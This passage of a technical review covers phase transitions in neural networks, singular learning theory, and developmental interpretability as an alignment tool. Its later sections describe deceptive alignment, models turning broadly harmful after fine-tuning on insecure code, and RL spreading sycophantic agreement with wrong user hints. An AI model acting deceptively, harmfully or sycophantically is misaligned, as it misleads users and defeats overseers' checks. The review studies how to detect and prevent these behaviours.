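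The experiment did not settle whether the transition is first-order, as Rubin and colleagues' theory suggests. At the two largest values of p, U fell below zero, which can indicate a first-order transition. But runs near such a transition should also separate into two groups, one that generalizes and one that does not, and the values of m formed a single group.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, trained 30 networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97. They used the sum of the squared weights as the order parameter and treated training time as temperature and weight decay as a magnetic field. Hidden units have no positions, so they placed strongly interacting units next to each other on a line and merged neighboring pairs, as in renormalization. They calculated five critical exponents from the effect of merging, and these agreed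 with direct measurements to within 1–10%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. All five exponents follow from two fitted numbers, and both sets of estimates come from networks of the same design and size. The line of units is also a poor stand-in for physical space, because the closest pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant ones. In standard theory, merging pairs should give eigenvalues of the form 2^y, which are positive for any real exponent y, but one of the two fitted values is −1.62. Chen and colleagues fairly call their framework an effective description, but it does not show that grokking gets sharper in larger networks.

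Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the delay before grokking with a law from chemistry in which waiting times depend exponentially on energy. The study replaced energy with a free energy that combines a network's loss and complexity. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the change in free energy explained little of the variation in their delays. In a second type of network, even the direction of the relationship depended on how the study identified transitions. The energy in the chemical law is the height of the barrier between two states, but the study used the difference in free energy between the states. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

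### Sudden abilities in language models

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described as "emergent" abilities that seemed to be absent from smaller language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can create the jump. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with a probability of 50% scores 0.1%. At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a score that stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

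Longer answers make the rise even steeper. With 100 tokens, a model that gets each token right 95% of the time scores 0.6%, and one that gets each token right 99% of the time scores 37%. The scoring method can therefore produce a jump that looks like a phase transition, so a claim of a phase transition needs an order parameter that does not itself create the jump. A score that gives partial credit, such as the average log-probability of the correct tokens, avoids this problem.

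Changing the score removes some reported jumps but not all. Barez and colleagues cite sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. In one case, a language model trained to fill in missing words had a steep drop in its loss as it developed attention patterns that follow grammar. Averages can also hide jumps. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn many separate skills, each perhaps abruptly, and that the total loss looks smooth because models learn these skills at different times.

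Conversely, gradual changes inside a network can add up to an abrupt change in its behavior. Suppose twelve attention heads together steadily raise the correct token's score from −6 to 6, while the only alternative stays at 0. The token's softmax probability then rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, but most of that increase, from 12% to 88%, comes in the middle third of the score's rise. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and colleagues observed something similar in small transformers learning to continue repeated sequences. Many heads developed gradually and their contributions were largely additive, but the network's overall performance changed sharply.

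Grokking is partly gradual, so the jump in accuracy is a poor guide to when the underlying mechanism began to form. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, then measured how strongly the network used that method at earlier points in training. The components that carry out the general rule had grown steadily while test accuracy was still low. Accuracy rose sharply only when this mechanism replaced what the network had memorized.

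Even when performance really does jump as models get larger, it is hard to test whether the jump is a phase transition. If model size is the control variable, researchers need some other measure of system size to check whether the jump sharpens as the system grows. Most reports of emergent abilities do not identify one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* justifies the term "phase transition" by appealing to Rubin and colleagues' theory, which it says "extends naturally" from two-layer networks. But that theory does not specify which quantity should jump in a language model, or when.

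Phase transitions can be forecast without a theory of them. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on a task makes the corresponding ability appear in less capable models. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Their rule is a fitted curve and does not explain why the ability appears.

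### Which uses are earned

The table applies the physicists' criteria to the main claims.

| Change | Control variable | Sharpens with size? | Calculated in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect generalization in the binary perceptron | Examples per weight | Yes, by proof | Yes, including the location |
| Generalization in modular addition | Fraction of pairs in the training set | Yes, over a limited range | A minimum dataset in a toy model, but not the value for transformers |
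| The delay in grokking | None, because it is a change over time | Not shown | The effect of initial scale, but not the delay itself |
| Abilities that appear in larger language models | Usually model size | Usually untested | No |

The boundary between ordered and chaotic random networks can also be called a phase transition, because theorists calculated both its location and how it shifts with width. The term is reasonable but provisional for modular addition, since testing a wider range of sizes could still reveal a crossover. "Sudden improvement" is a more accurate term for the moment a network groks, or for a language model's sudden gain on a benchmark, until someone identifies a control variable and shows that the change sharpens with size.

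## Singular learning theory and the choice between solutions

In the binary perceptron, the sudden jump to perfect generalization results from a trade-off between the number of possible students and the errors they make. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) describes a similar trade-off for models with continuous weights. It measures the volume of weights around each solution that perform almost as well, and uses this to calculate which solution Bayesian learning would favor.

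### Measuring the room around a solution

Many settings of a neural network's weights can give the same function. The output stays the same if two hidden units in the same layer are swapped along with their weights, or if a ReLU unit's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights are divided by it. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. In a two-layer linear network, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix G. Classical statistics assumes that each setting gives a different function and that the loss curves upward in every direction around the best one. Neural networks violate these assumptions, so statisticians call them singular.

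Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When only the neighborhood of one solution counts, it is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The table gives three examples with two weights, u and v, from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026).

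| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | λ | Volume left when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 1/100 |
| (u + v)² | A strip of width proportional to √ε | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| u²v⁴ | A region hugging both axes | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

In simple cases, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, each in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and each in which it stays constant adds nothing. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2, so 2λ is an effective number of weights. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance ε is halved.

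Smooth changes of coordinates don't affect λ, so rescaling the weights cannot change λ, although it can change sharpness. In the earlier example of a network with output uv and target 1, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, however sharp.

### Free energy and the switch between solutions

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a prior probability density φ(w) over all settings and multiplies each by the probability that it gives to the data. If the loss L(w) is the average negative log-probability per example, n examples multiply the density by e^(−nL(w)). The result, after rescaling, is the posterior. The free energy of a region of weights is

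F = −ln ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

and a region with lower free energy has more of the posterior probability. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much to the integral, and they fill a volume of about n^(−λ). This gives Watanabe's formula,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region.

Physicists use the same integral for a body in equilibrium, with nL in place of the energy divided by the temperature. The second term comes from entropy, the logarithm of the available volume. λ corresponds to a heat capacity, because raising the temperature raises the average energy in proportion to λ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also gives the expected Bayesian generalization error as λ/n, which is 0.005 for λ = 50 and 10,000 examples.

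Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 10. The simple solution pays 0.01n for its worse fit, and the complex one pays 10 ln n for its complexity:

| Examples, n | Cost of worse fit | Cost of complexity | Posterior preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | Simple, overwhelmingly |
| 8,500 | 85 | 90.5 | Simple, by about 240 to 1 |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | Even |
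| 9,500 | 95 | 91.6 | Complex, by about 30 to 1 |

The preference reverses while the dataset grows by only 12%. This is a Bayesian phase transition, with the number of examples as its control variable. The formula leaves out terms that hardly change with n, and these can shift the point at which the preference reverses. If they favored the simple solution by 5, the reversal would come about 560 examples later.

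When two solutions fit equally well, they differ only in the complexity term. Apart from the neglected terms, a difference of 2 in λ then favors the simpler solution by a factor of n², or a million to one for 1,000 examples.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two parameters, but a network may have billions. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling weights around a trained solution w* from a density proportional to

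exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²), with β = 1/ln n

The second term keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

This works for the same reason as the equipartition theorem. Each direction in which the loss is a parabola contributes an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), whatever the curvature. It therefore adds 1/2 to the estimate, while directions in which the loss is constant add nothing.

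To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines a gradient computed on a small batch, a pull back toward w* and some random noise. The user has to choose several settings:

- Step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the sampler diverges.
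- The run must continue until the loss stops rising. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of the samples in their main experiments.
- The strength of the pull, γ, should usually be between 1 and 10. A stronger pull can drown out the information in the loss.

If the sampler moves to a point with lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true λ.

Deep linear networks provide a check on estimates of the learning coefficient λ, because Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their coefficients in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 such networks, with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely matched the formula. The sampler needed tuning, because the largest networks required steps 25 times smaller than the smallest networks did, and some runs diverged. The comparison is also inexact, because the formula gives the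 lowest λ among all the best solutions, while the sampler estimates λ at one of them. Lau and colleagues expected the two values to differ little but could not be certain.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, ran a stricter test by estimating λ at different solutions within the same deep linear network, where the true values are known. Of the five sampling methods they tested, the most accurate was a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight, as RMSProp does. They also found that existing convergence proofs do not apply, because the proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow faster than that limit. Why the local estimates work so well is an open question.

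### A toy network that stores six features

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the free energy formula on a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In a better solution, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

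The network has 18 parameters, so an ordinary model of this size would have λ = 9. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which lowers its λ to 8.5. The pentagon has the same symmetry, and its sixth arrow's two weights and bias are also free to vary, so its λ is 7. Its loss is 0.0687, compared with 0.0482 for the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues used these numbers and an estimate of the constant terms to predict that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601. They then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets for each value of n, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples, which is a success of the second grade.

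The constant terms matter more here than in the example above. Chen and colleagues write that these terms are not well understood, and they assume that most of the contribution comes from the prior. Without the prior's contribution, the formula would predict the switch at about n = 445. The predicted change is also gradual, with the odds moving from about 10 to 1 for the pentagon at n = 475 to about 10 to 1 for the hexagon at n = 730.

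The researchers then trained the same network with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss stalled at levels matching solutions they had already classified, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. As in the Bayesian case, the network moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss.

But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which they had confirmed in the posterior, never occurred during training. They pointed out that the two kinds of transition need not match, since two regions may be too far apart for gradient descent to move between them, or separated by a high barrier. They proposed a weaker link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which is that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions.

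The evidence for this hypothesis is suggestive. Free energy calculations supported it for most of the observed transitions and were inconclusive for two. Most of the transitions involve solutions with four arrows, where the loss is not smooth enough for Watanabe's theorems and λ has to be estimated. The estimates for the most degenerate of these solutions were negative at the standard settings. The hypothesis also doesn't predict when a transition will happen, because the number of examples stays fixed during training.

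### Waiting times and task difficulty

Lakkapragada's attempt to predict such times with the Arrhenius law, described in the previous section, had an inconsistent sign as well as a weak fit. The study defines the change in free energy as the earlier value minus the later one but treats it as negative, which would mean that free energy rises when a network groks. The theory predicts the opposite, so even a close fit would have been hard to interpret. A second test used 60 networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. The waiting times fell into three clusters, probably in part because of how the study detected transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

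The same study measured how λ changes as a task gets harder. The clearest result came from two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs. The matrices such a network can represent form a smooth surface of dimension r(200 − r), so λ should be half of that, 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was 87.3r − 0.43r², apart from a constant. It has the predicted quadratic form, but its coefficients are 13% and 14% too small.

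For polynomials of degree d, the estimates fell well below the expected value of about d/2, especially when the inputs came from a narrow range. A likely reason is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are tiny. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x²⁰ has almost no effect on the loss, so it can vary freely during sampling. At the highest degrees, the 500 training examples also could not determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada suggests instead that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited range, but the values of a polynomial on any interval determine all its coefficients.

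In the third case, networks that compress data through a layer of r units, λ rose almost exactly linearly with r. No theory had predicted this. The number of weights in these networks also rises linearly with r, so the result does not show whether λ reflects the difficulty of the data or the size of the network.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The main objection to using SLT for neural networks is that its theorems describe how a posterior changes as the dataset grows, whereas gradient descent updates a single network over time on a fixed dataset. Supporters of the theory acknowledge this. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the match between the two "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory's link to stages of training as conjectural.

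One reply is to use the theory only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) defines a Bayesian model at each point of training, centered on the current weights and restricted to nearby settings. λ then describes the landscape around the network, regardless of how the network got there. This makes λ a legitimate measurement, but the theory no longer predicts where training will go next.

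A more ambitious reply is that noisy gradient descent itself drifts toward solutions with low λ. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied this for gradient descent with a small learning rate and equal noise in all directions. The loss u²v⁴ from the table shows the effect. It is zero along two lines, u = 0, where λ is 1/2, and v = 0, where λ is 1/4. Suppose the weights start on the line u = 0. Averaging over the fast bouncing in u leaves a drift along the line of

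−2/v

in Larsson's units. The weights move toward v = 0, faster as they get closer, and then stay on that line. The cause is familiar from the theory of gradient noise: the valley around u = 0 widens as v shrinks, and bouncing pushes the weights toward its wider parts.

Larsson derived a candidate for the limiting motion on any analytic loss, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. In this motion, the weights move between regions connected by zero loss, each with a lower λ than the last. Larsson has not proved that the real motion converges to this candidate. The result does not cover ReLU networks or the uneven noise of real batches. It also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ is defined for the loss on the whole distribution.

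Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compared the solutions found by stochastic gradient descent with the Bayesian posterior. They model late training as slow diffusion through a porous material, in which λ affects how easily the weights spread, and predict that gradient descent ends in a distorted version of the posterior. They trained many small networks on artificial data and grouped the solutions into clusters. Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling gave the clusters different probabilities, but after a correction the two distributions were almost identical. The correction contains a length scale that they chose by comparing the theory with the trained networks, so the result is closer to a first-grade fit than to a prediction. The theory also assumes that training reaches a steady state and does not cover Adam.

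Experiments on larger networks are consistent with this. When Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. The link between λ and accuracy is a correlation, and the same changes also lower sharpness.

In an intervention experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They calculated how each training example affects the λ of each solution, then reweighted the examples to make one solution more complex than the other. After retraining, the share of networks that had learned each rule shifted in the predicted direction. This comes close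 to the fifth grade, but the theory did not predict the size of the shift. Reweighting the data also changes the gradients directly, so the change in λ may not have caused the shift.

Grokking shows how much of the problem the theory leaves open. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe it as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with lower λ and similar training loss. They derived λ for two-layer networks whose units square their input. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, a typical solution has

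λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as the network is not too wide. With p = 97 and K = 100, this is 14,500, barely less than half the number of weights, 14,550. A solution has a much lower λ only if it is special, for example because it uses few distinct units. Estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalization. But Cullen and colleagues explicitly separate which solution the posterior prefers from when gradient descent gets there, and their formulas answer only the first question.

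### Whether a low λ means a simple function

Even if gradient descent favors low λ, that would not explain why networks learn simple functions. Joar Skalse raised this objection in 2023, and Lau and colleagues accept it. λ measures how precisely a particular network's weights must be set to compute a function, so explaining which functions that network learns by their low λ is nearly circular.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1:

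f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a very simple function, such as one that returns its input, and let f₂ be a huge table of random values. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ is 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ is only 1/16 because w⁸ is so flat there. Measured by λ, the random table is therefore the simpler solution.

They reply that the example is contrived, because a real network's weights define a computation, much as source code does, rather than blending two ready-made functions. They raise the possibility, still to be investigated, that λ therefore agrees with more general measures of simplicity across many kinds of network. Until someone shows this, researchers must calculate λ independently for each kind of function before they can use SLT to predict which ones a network will favor.

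### How far the samples may stray

λ is defined by what happens as ε shrinks to zero, but a sampler explores a region of finite size. Ji and colleagues give a formula for what it measures when the loss is a bowl. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

With a million examples and γ = 1, nβ is about 72,000. In theory, directions with curvature 0.01 and 0.0000001 should each contribute 1/2 to the estimate. The first contributes almost exactly that, but the second contributes only 0.004. In practice, the estimate therefore counts directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold that depends on the settings.

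For ordinary networks, nobody knows the true λ, so the settings can't be checked against it. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing only estimates made with the same settings on closely related networks. They have not proved that their soft pull toward w* gives the right value, though their experiments suggest it does.

The difficulty is greater in language models. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that sampling with the usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull. They therefore kept their samples inside a region where predictions barely change, and calculated how much of each estimate came from ordinary curvature. Estimates from samplers that leave this region also reflect higher-order changes in the loss, which describe the landscape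 some distance from the trained network.

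## Developmental interpretability as a tool for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. A network could pass every behavioral test and still have learned something that makes it act differently later. Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, so it might reveal such a problem while developers can still correct it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the usual study of finished models to an autopsy and proposes watching training for "precursors to unsafe cognition" and intervening before they develop.

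The proposal works best if structure forms in stages that a measurement can detect. The standard example is the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that lets a language model continue a repeated phrase. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", some heads help find the earlier "the" and others copy the word that followed it. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. According to Kendiukhov, every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the circuit formed at the same time. The amount by which earlier context improved the models' predictions rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4.

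### What a useful alarm must do

Finding such a stage in a finished run is much easier than warning of a dangerous one. A useful alarm would have to meet four conditions:

- It gives advance warning. A signal that changes together with the model's behavior comes too late to prevent the change.
- It raises few false alarms. In a model with 144 components and 154 saved checkpoints, there are 22,176 measurements to check. A detector that is wrong 1% of the time would raise about 220 false alarms in one training run.
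- It points to a named mechanism. A rise in complexity might mean that a model has learned French or that it has learned to deceive, and the number alone does not distinguish them.
- It does better than watching the loss and testing behavior, which developers already do at lower cost.

Barez and colleagues argue that the usual behavioral safety measures do not reliably stop sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model acts as intended during training while pursuing other aims. But they write that it is unclear whether current methods for studying a network's mechanisms can deal with such failures, and they cite calls for the field to make falsifiable and reproducible claims.

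### Stages in a small transformer

In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages in training by tracking the LLC, the measure of a solution's complexity from the previous section. Their main network was a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. The estimated LLC changed in distinct stages, which they separated at the points where it leveled off. These stages matched changes in what the network could do. It first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer common sequences, and then formed the induction circuit.

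This is evidence that the LLC responds to real structure, although Hoogland and colleagues called it only suggestive. They identified the stage boundaries after training, and nobody can recognize a plateau until the curve has been flat for a while. The structural changes also happened at the same time as the changes in the LLC, not after them. The study therefore supports using the LLC to detect stages, but not to warn of them in advance.

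A single LLC for the whole network cannot show where a change happens, so in 2024 George Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in the same network by holding all other weights fixed. Heads with different roles developed different curves during training. The method also led the researchers to a previously unidentified circuit that handles common sequences of several tokens. It succeeded in linking a measurement to a mechanism, but most of the roles were already known, and the researchers needed other methods to work out what the new circuit does.

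### Choosing data to build or block a circuit

An intervention is a stronger test than a match between curves. Wang and Murfet tried to choose training data that would produce a particular internal structure, an approach they call "patterning". Their method uses susceptibilities, a term from physics. Physicists can use a magnet's random fluctuations to work out how strongly it would respond to a weak magnetic field, without applying the field. Similarly, random changes to a network's weights can show how its structure would respond to a small change in the training data.

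For one attention head and one token in the training text, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the extra loss from varying that head's weights while all others stay fixed, ℓ is the loss on the token, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance over weights sampled near the trained network. A large positive or negative χ means that the head affects this token differently from an average token. χ is also proportional to the rate at which the average of φ would change if the token had slightly more weight in the data.

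A matrix χ collects these values for every head and token. For a small change in the data, dh, the structural measurements change by

dμ = χ dh

The singular value decomposition, used earlier on linear networks, splits χ into pairs of patterns. Each pair has one pattern in the data and one across the heads, linked with a strength σ. To move the heads one unit along their pattern, the researcher shifts the data by 1/σ along the paired pattern. If σ is 5, the shift is 0.2.

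Garrett Baker and colleagues had found that the second pair in the small language model links repeated phrases to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet therefore predicted that giving tokens in repeated phrases more weight would speed up the circuit's formation and that giving them less would delay or prevent it. They trained 16 new networks, multiplying the loss on the tokens that scored most strongly on the pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four networks for each value.

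With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated phrases more strongly. Networks trained on normal data usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. The researchers used a standard test of induction behavior as well as the susceptibilities, so the result does not depend only on their own measure.

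This is a successful intervention, the fifth grade of test, but only for the direction of the effect, because the theory did not predict how many steps earlier or later the circuit would form. The result is also less surprising than the mathematics may make it seem, since a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training does not reward it for doing so. None of the four settings selected repeated phrases directly, without susceptibilities, so the experiment does not show whether susceptibilities work better than that simpler approach. Blocking the induction circuit also changed how the heads responded to numbers, word endings and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly selective.

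### Two rules that fit the same data

The bracket experiment in the previous section is closer to the alignment problem, because nobody can tell from the training loss whether a network has learned the nesting rule or the counting rule. The two rules give different answers on strings that the training data leave out, such as "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not nested. A network that uses the nesting rule scores near 1 on these strings, and one that uses the counting rule scores near 0.

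To find examples that would favor one rule, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks with a wide range of scores. They then generated two kinds of extra training data. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end, and they expected these to raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings have a small imbalance in their counts and have too many closing brackets for more of their length, and they expected these to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Both rules reject all these strings, so the new data did not reveal which rule was correct.

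They checked the effect on the LLC in 15 existing networks and then trained 100 new ones on each dataset:

| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Average score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | Raise it for the nesting rule | Rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for the counting rule | 0.004 |
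| With "almost equal" strings | Raise it for the counting rule | Fell for both, and more for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as predicted, and all 100 networks learned to count. The second moved the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making the nesting rule simpler, not by making the counting rule more complex as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the theory, which describes very small changes. The mismatch matters for safety because a developer who judged the second intervention only by its outcome would have gained confidence in the wrong explanation.

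The experiment also began with networks that had already learned each rule. To steer a model away from a dangerous goal in the same way, developers would first need examples of models that have the goal and a way to recognize them. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the networks were small, that susceptibilities take a lot of computation to estimate, and that the connection to safety-related behavior needs further study.

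### The billion-parameter test

Ji and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison between the geometry of a network's loss and the network's mechanisms. They studied how Pythia-1B, at all 154 of its published checkpoints, predicts the next closing bracket in nested strings with up to four types of bracket. The model has 144 components, made up of 128 attention heads and 16 fully connected blocks.

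The researchers first identified the mechanism without using geometry, which gave them an independent result to check the geometry against. They removed components, traced the effects and assigned 26 components to a five-stage circuit. To confirm the circuit, they erased the part of its activity that represents which brackets are still open. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

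They then measured the curvature around each component and compared how it changed between successive checkpoints with how the component's causal effect changed. The causal effect is how much the predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. They corrected for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table gives median rank correlations for three measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement in order and 0 means none.

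| Measurement | With the component's own causal effect | With the typical causal effect across the model |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature in the component's weights | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when the component's output is rescaled | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature tracked the causal effect in 97% of the components, and the association held on a second set of inputs. But total curvature was almost as strongly related to the effect of the typical component as to that of the component being measured. It can therefore indicate that the model as a whole is changing, but it is little help in locating the change.

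The effective number of constrained directions is the closest of the three to the LLC, and it was more specific to each component. But it worked worst for the components that mattered most, the 26 inside the circuit, where the correlation was only 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that once a circuit component has formed, its influence grows along directions that are already constrained, so the component becomes more important while the count stays about the same.

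The third measurement was accurate and specific. However, it tests how predictions respond to a slight change in a component's output, which is close to a mild form of removing the component. Its success is useful but depends little on the parts of singular learning theory that go beyond ordinary curvature.

Other results show how an alarm could miss something. Eight heads in the first layer do overlapping work, so removing one has little effect, but removing all eight has a large effect. Their summed curvature correlated with the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing them together (0.03). At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as their causal effects on the artificial strings (correlation 0.64), but the correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified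 the circuit.

Theory predicted the direction of the main correlations but not their size, so this result is weaker than a parameter-free prediction. The study also compared changes that happen at the same time, so it cannot show that one gives advance warning of the other. Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and only in part, so there was no sudden stage to detect. The study's main contribution is a standard of evidence in which researchers first identify the mechanism through interventions, then check that the geometry matches it.

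### Sudden changes during harmful fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as code with security flaws, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. An alarm would be useful here because developers might be monitoring only the narrow task while the broader change happens.

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues made the effect easier to study by producing it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and by training only a very small set of added weights. During fine-tuning, the learned direction of these weights changed abruptly, which corresponded to a sudden change in behavior. The researchers called both changes phase transitions, though "sudden change" is the safer term by physicists' criteria.

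In the same year, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch measured how the distribution of a model's answers changed during such fine-tuning, and how much of that change concerned alignment rather than, say, the length of the answers. They wrote order parameters in plain English and had another language model score the answers. They also found that the model's behavior changed after the size of the gradient had peaked.

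That delay is the most direct hint of advance warning, and recording the gradient takes almost no extra computation. But the delay was observed, not predicted by a theory, and a large gradient can have many harmless causes. To use the gradient as an alarm, researchers would have to fix a threshold on one set of runs and apply it to new ones, including runs on harmless data with equally abrupt changes. They could then count missed cases and false alarms, and compare the warning time with that of a simple behavioral test repeated every few steps.

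### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes rewarded answers more likely, can also spread behavior that nobody intended to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the score of a given answer stays fixed, the average level T of the trait changes by

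ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the selection term of the Price equation. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and an update makes those answers 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance between agreement and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%. A trait can therefore spread merely because it often occurs with success, the way long tails might in a population of birds.

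Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final tests. The equation closely matched the measured rise in this behavior.

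The experiment shows that the trait can spread without a direct reward. The match with the equation is weaker evidence because the equation is an identity. It uses the model's probabilities after each update to account for a change that has already happened, so any mismatch would come mainly from sampling error. Soubki and colleagues propose that the same mechanism explains emergent misalignment, but their arithmetic tests do not establish this.

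Forecasting requires estimating ω before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for the reward itself. In its equation, reward rises at a rate proportional to the spread of rewards among a model's answers to the same question, because training has nothing to select if all the answers are equally good. The developers fitted one constant on a single run, then used the model from before reinforcement learning to predict the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. This is much better than a separate fit for each run, but a correlation mainly tests whether the equation predicts which gains are larger, and training deliberately rewarded the quantities being predicted.

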